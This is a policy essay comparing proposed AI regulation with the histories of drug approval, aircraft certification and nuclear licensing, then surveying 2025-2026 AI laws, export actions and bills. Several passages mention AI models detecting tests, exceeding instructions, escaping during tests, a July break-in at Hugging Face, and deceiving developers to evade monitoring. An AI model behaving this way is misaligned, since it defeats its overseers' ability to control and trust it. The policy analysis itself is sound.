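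Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician, estimates that about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a 39-fold improvement. Certification was only one of the causes. Jet engines also became more reliable, radar and simulators improved, and airlines knew that crashes frightened customers away. But regulators made many of these improvements compulsory, so careless airlines had to adopt them too.

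Certifying a new airliner typically takes five to nine years. Makers of small planes say that lawsuits hurt them more than certification. American factories built about 18,000 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, when Congress barred most claims over planes more than 18 years old. Fuel prices and a glut of used planes also hurt sales, but liability, which Ball prefers to approval, can be expensive too.

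### The 737 MAX

The cost of approval also encourages manufacturers to modify old designs. In 2011 Boeing needed to respond quickly to a more efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane carried two.

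The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had too few specialists to check everything, so it delegated most of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the plane did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company wanted to avoid compulsory simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the training proved necessary. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

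In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States did so two days later.

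The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became safer, so delegation alone does not explain the 737 MAX crashes. Delegation became dangerous when the employees doing the checks answered to managers with a deadline, and the agency could not tell which of their judgements to check again. An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies, because they employ most of the people who understand frontier models. It would also have to notice changes made after an assessment. The FAA failed to do this with MCAS, and developers change models much more often than Boeing changes planes.

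### Nuclear power and the plants nobody built

The rules for nuclear power came before any serious accident at a commercial reactor. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954 but required a federal licence for each reactor. Three years later, a government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. A company needed one permit to build a plant and another to run it, and had to show that the plant could survive specified accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. Opponents could challenge both permits at public hearings.

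American reactors have been very safe for the public. Studies have not shown that radiation from the Three Mile Island accident killed anyone.

The industry stopped growing, however. In 1973 the government predicted that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The actual share was about 20%. New orders stopped, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Dozens of reactors already under construction still opened after 1978. The essay therefore concedes in a footnote that its opening claim, that the United States built no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, is not quite fair.

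AI Impacts blames a regulatory ratchet, in which regulators kept adding requirements until new nuclear plants were no longer economical. There is good evidence for part of this. Regulators changed the rules during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work, and long delays were very expensive when interest rates were high.

Growth in electricity use also slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, from about 7% a year, a rate that doubles use in a decade. Utilities cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. Nuclear orders collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, so neither the accident nor the rules that followed it can have started the decline.

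Poor construction management also raised costs. A 2020 study led by MIT found that costs rose even when builders repeated a standard design, and that most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules were one cause among several. The Vogtle plant in Georgia began construction in 2013 under a simpler system that combined the two permits, but its two new reactors still finished seven years late and cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. Critics of regulation could reply that the country had lost its experienced builders during a 30-year gap in construction, which regulation had helped to cause.

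Public fear could stop even a finished plant. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and it never sold power commercially. Regulation, weak demand, bad management and fear all contributed, each made the others worse, and nobody has convincingly shown how much each one mattered.

Whatever the causes, coal supplied much of the electricity that nuclear plants would otherwise have produced. A common estimate is that coal kills about 25 people, mostly through air pollution, for each terawatt-hour, which is enough electricity to supply about 95,000 American homes for a year. The same estimate for nuclear power is about 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely, but the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would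 come to 0.6 per terawatt-hour, about a fortieth of coal's figure.

If nuclear power had reached its forecast share in 2000, it would have supplied roughly 1,360 more terawatt-hours that year. If all of that had replaced coal, about 34,000 fewer people would have died. That figure is probably too high, because some of the new plants would have replaced gas, and the estimate of deaths from coal comes largely from European data. Regulation also caused only part of the shortfall. Still, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's job was to prevent radiation accidents, and it did not consider deaths from the coal plants that kept running when it made decisions.

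| | Medicines | Aircraft | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brought the rules | Over 100 deaths in 1937, then thalidomide | Frequent crashes, and an industry that wanted passengers' trust | Fear of an accident that had not yet happened |
| What the applicant must show | Safety since 1938, and effectiveness since 1962 | A design, factory and aircraft that meet detailed standards | A plant that can survive specified accidents |
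| What happened to safety | No second thalidomide, but some dangerous drugs passed | Risk per boarding fell about 39-fold in some 50 years | One large core destroyed, with no proven radiation deaths among the public |
| What the rules cost | Fewer and later drugs, by a disputed amount | Years of certification, and a reason to stretch old designs | Higher building costs, and some of the deaths from coal |

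### What the regulators could measure

All three kinds of regulator could count the harm they were trying to prevent, or at least the failures that lead to it. They could also learn from repetition, because a drug trial observes thousands of patients, airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and nuclear engineers had records of pumps and valves. In each industry, experts could compare the evidence with a standard, such as whether patients on a drug did better than those on a placebo.

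Some AI risks fit this pattern well. A regulator could put 10,000 medical questions to a chatbot, have doctors mark the answers and set a maximum rate of dangerous errors. Misuse fits less well. Researchers can run a repeatable trial in which one group of novices gets a model and another gets only ordinary reference works, then measure how far each group gets with a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. But nobody has agreed how much extra help from the model is too much.

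To test for loss of control, developers can count how often a model exceeds its instructions, and repeat the test far more cheaply than a drug company can repeat a trial. But the count is only a proxy for the harm that matters, as mice were for pregnant women, and it can mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested. There is also no agreed standard for how rare attempted escapes must be.

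Approval need not wait for a standard. Modern drug trials hardly existed when the 1938 act took effect, and Kelsey turned down thalidomide without such a trial. The 1962 amendments then made companies run controlled trials on a large scale. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the maker can create demand for better measurement.

The nuclear record suggests that a regulator without a safety standard can keep adding requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its numerical safety goals in 1986, eight years after the last plant order of that era. Until then, officials who wanted another safety feature had no agreed standard for when a plant was already safe enough. An AI agency that began without a standard might also keep adding requirements unless it said early on what evidence would satisfy it.

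### The cases people remember

People arguing about AI choose their precedents from a biased sample. They remember thalidomide because it was a disaster and nuclear power because its growth stopped. They seldom mention sewing machines or bicycles, which spread without approval and did little harm. And no one can name a drug that a company abandoned in 1965 because the trials would have cost too much. Approval seems more necessary than it usually is if we look only at famous disasters, and more destructive if we look only at stalled industries.

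AI Impacts has collected examples of technologies that societies have held back, including geoengineering, human cloning and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. These cases show that countries can restrain a single technology without becoming police states, which some opponents of an AI pause doubt. But AI Impacts looked for cases where restraint had worked, so the list can't show how often it does. AI Impacts acknowledges that most technologies never face such limits and that successful bans take a concerted effort.

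The official American count of thalidomide victims stayed at 17 partly because doctors had not recorded who received the pills. Without those records, some survivors grew up believing that the drug had not caused their injuries, and one learned only in her fifties that it had.

Comparing countries that treated the same technology differently avoids some of this bias. West Germany sold thalidomide while the United States withheld approval, and Peltzman used Britain to check his estimate of lost drugs. Such comparisons are possible because the harm from a medicine mostly stays in the country that allows it, although about half of the 17 official American thalidomide cases involved pills from abroad. If a superintelligence escaped control in one country, it might leave no unaffected country for comparison.

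## Which comparisons the laws and agreements of 2025 and 2026 follow

By December 2026 the European Union, the American federal government and several American states had written rules for advanced AI, drawing on different precedents. No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get official approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. The American government blocked two models for a few weeks in June 2026, but it used export law, which exists mainly to keep militarily useful goods from hostile countries.

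The last column of the table describes how each instrument works, which is not always how its authors justified it.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What they must do, and when | Maximum penalty | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers offering models in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10^25 training operations | Document the model; for the largest, also test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Product safety |
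| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers and importers of products, including software | Nothing in advance; pay for harm from a defect | Damages, with no cap | Ordinary products |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report at each release, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Supervision of companies |
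| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Supervision of companies |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Volunteers | Give the government early access | None | Software |
| US export controls | Anyone exporting listed chips or a model the government names | Get a licence before the transfer | 20 years in prison | Weapons |
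| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Submit to federal testing before release | No upper limit; at least $1 million a day | Medicines, in part |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Everyone | Build no superintelligence; get approval for other advanced AI | 20 years in prison, closure of the company | No precedent, with nuclear penalties |

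Laws that treat AI like an ordinary product, or its developer like a supervised company, have passed, while proposals to treat a model like a medicine or ban it altogether are still bills. Export controls are the one stricter measure already in law. They draw on weapons policy and carry prison sentences.

China requires something close to approval. Since 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to file a security assessment, and in practice it waits for the authorities to accept the filing before it launches. But a model could pass and still be very good at escaping from a sandbox, because the assessment is largely about forbidden content. Under the technical standard, for example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer.

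The maximum fines also differ. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, while the largest fine for one violation of SB 53 would be about ten minutes' revenue.

### Europe: AI as a product

The EU AI Act follows the model of product safety law. Its recitals tie it to the framework behind the CE mark, which manufacturers put on toys and lifts to declare that they meet European safety rules, and Hatz draws the same connection. Once the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, take effect, providers will have to complete a conformity assessment before sale. In most cases they will do this themselves, but an outside body checks some products, including many medical devices.

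The Act sets a different procedure for general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", a term more familiar from banking. The developer must attack the model to find weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, fine their developers, and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

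The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. If training efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier example, the European threshold will keep covering models of a given capability for about two years longer.

Product law is hard to apply to harm that occurs before a product is sold. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires developers of the largest models to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of those models. If a company's agents escaped during a test, the company could cite Article 2 and the Commission could cite Article 55. This is probably one reason lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents of 2026.

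The revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, is closer to the approach Ball prefers, in which compensation follows harm. It expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

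In many countries, the maker will still be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers who cannot predict what a model will be able to do may well try this defence. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

### American states: supervising the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the company-level rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Each developer sets its own standard, and the state can punish it for breaking its own rules but cannot reject the framework as too weak. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires.

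The law covers developers' internal use of models to some extent, because large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use to the state. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model "evading the control" of its developer as a possible cause.

SB 53's list of incidents that a company must report is narrower. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the July break-in at Hugging Face, the most famous AI accident of the year. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It also excludes deception during tests designed to bring that behaviour out. So it is arguable whether SB 53 obliged OpenAI to report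 the break-in.

The findings in California's SB 53 cite a 2025 report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice. The experts pointed to tobacco and oil companies that knew about the harm from their products long before the public did, a comparison that none of the four positions puts first. If concealment is the problem, SB 53's publication duties and whistleblower protections are sensible remedies, but they do much less about dangers that the company itself has not noticed.

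The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's changes removed that ban and brought the text close to California's law. They also put a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so the comparison with banking has shaped the choice of regulator.

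Other proposals rely on auditors. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits. In California, SB 813 as introduced in 2025 proposed private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A House discussion draft from June 2026 includes a similar "independent verification organization", as summarised in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

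Financial auditors compare a company's books with accounting rules that already exist. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, as saying that lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. Keith also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. That conflict of interest is much like the one among the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX. An audit can still check whether a company did what it promised, which is the main question under SB 53.

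An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notices to the public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the campaign group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many of the old one's safety and testing requirements.

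### Two American policies in ten days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that mostly treats AI as Narayanan and Kapoor would treat software. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to defend their computers, and a clearinghouse where companies and the government would find and fix software flaws. Developers could choose to give the government early access to their most capable models. Mondaq says the access period is up to 30 days, cut from a planned 90, and suggests that companies may feel they have little choice about taking part.

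The order also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for AI models. This clause does not change officials' powers under other laws.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers when it told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

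Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence and requires no public rule. The department cited the risk that users would get round the models' safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, told members of Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global. Nonproliferation policy addresses the same kind of risk, though Kessler did not mention nuclear weapons.

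Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5. In its letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the department found "appropriate safeguards" and waived the licence requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), neither side explained what had changed technically. OpenAI accepted a similar request to limit GPT-5.6 at first, but warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default".

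For 18 days, the government used a weapons-control law to regulate AI models much as the FDA regulates drugs, but without the procedures that make the FDA's decisions predictable. Officials had no deadline for an answer and kept no public record of the evidence, and, as Ball complained, nobody knew what would satisfy them. The government also acted after the models had launched. Supporters of approval before release could cite June as proof that the government can review a model within three weeks, while opponents could say it shows how a government behaves once it has such a power.

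The White House accord of September 2026 relies on self-regulation, so its legal form is similar to that of the June order, unlike the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic.

### Chips and diplomacy

Export controls on chips are the clearest use of the nuclear method. Hatz notes that researchers liken them to controls on bomb material, but when the US Commerce Department introduced the main controls in October 2022, the reason it gave was China's military use of advanced computing, including work on weapons of mass destruction. The US government could want to slow China's military without believing that AI itself is like a bomb.

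Its later decisions fit that narrower aim poorly and the uranium comparison even less well. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all these chips matched the one in the earlier example, they could carry out about 27 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 operations each. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

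Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, and on 16 November Commerce tightened the policy again with an interim rule to stop this. The rule moves chip controls away from the uranium model, because it covers the use of a chip that stays where it is. Members of both parties want to go further in the annual defence bill. Under one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely.

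The United States and China also agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The closest nuclear-age precedents are hotlines and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A channel may stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit training runs or let inspectors into data centres.

### Bills to test models, or to ban them

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to the government for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department, which also maintains America's nuclear warheads, would run the programme. The bill would penalise developers for refusing to take part but not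 for bad test results, so it resembles a clinical trial requirement without the FDA's power to refuse approval. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no action on the bill after it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, draws on almost every comparison in this debate. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), developers would then need federal approval before deployment. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, during development as well as after release.

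*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Casar as saying that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". It also likens the bill's 20-year prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though federal law is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years for making a nuclear weapon without authority. Sanders also cited Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles that both countries already had, and inspectors could count the missiles as they were destroyed. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a treaty would have to limit the chips or training runs that might produce it.

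The sponsors' documents define superintelligence differently. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models of 2026 already qualify. The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses the much narrower terms "exceeds" and "most domains". Neither document specifies whether the comparison is with average people or the best in each field. Both add a second test, whether a system is capable of disempowering humanity, which is closer to what the sponsors fear but much harder to measure.

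The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, and it lapses when that Congress ends in early January. The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, and in November Common Dreams quoted Sanders urging the new majority to ban superintelligence. But a bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, which is unlikely, it would be 11 senators and about 31 representatives short of overriding a veto.

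A milder bill, the FRONTIER Act, has better prospects. A Republican and a Democrat introduced it in the House in July, and it covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Its first version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Such self-improvement is central to the argument that no precedent fits, and Trahan would handle it much as regulators handle a bank's riskier business. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to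 the changes. None of the three speakers Keith heard in December was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.
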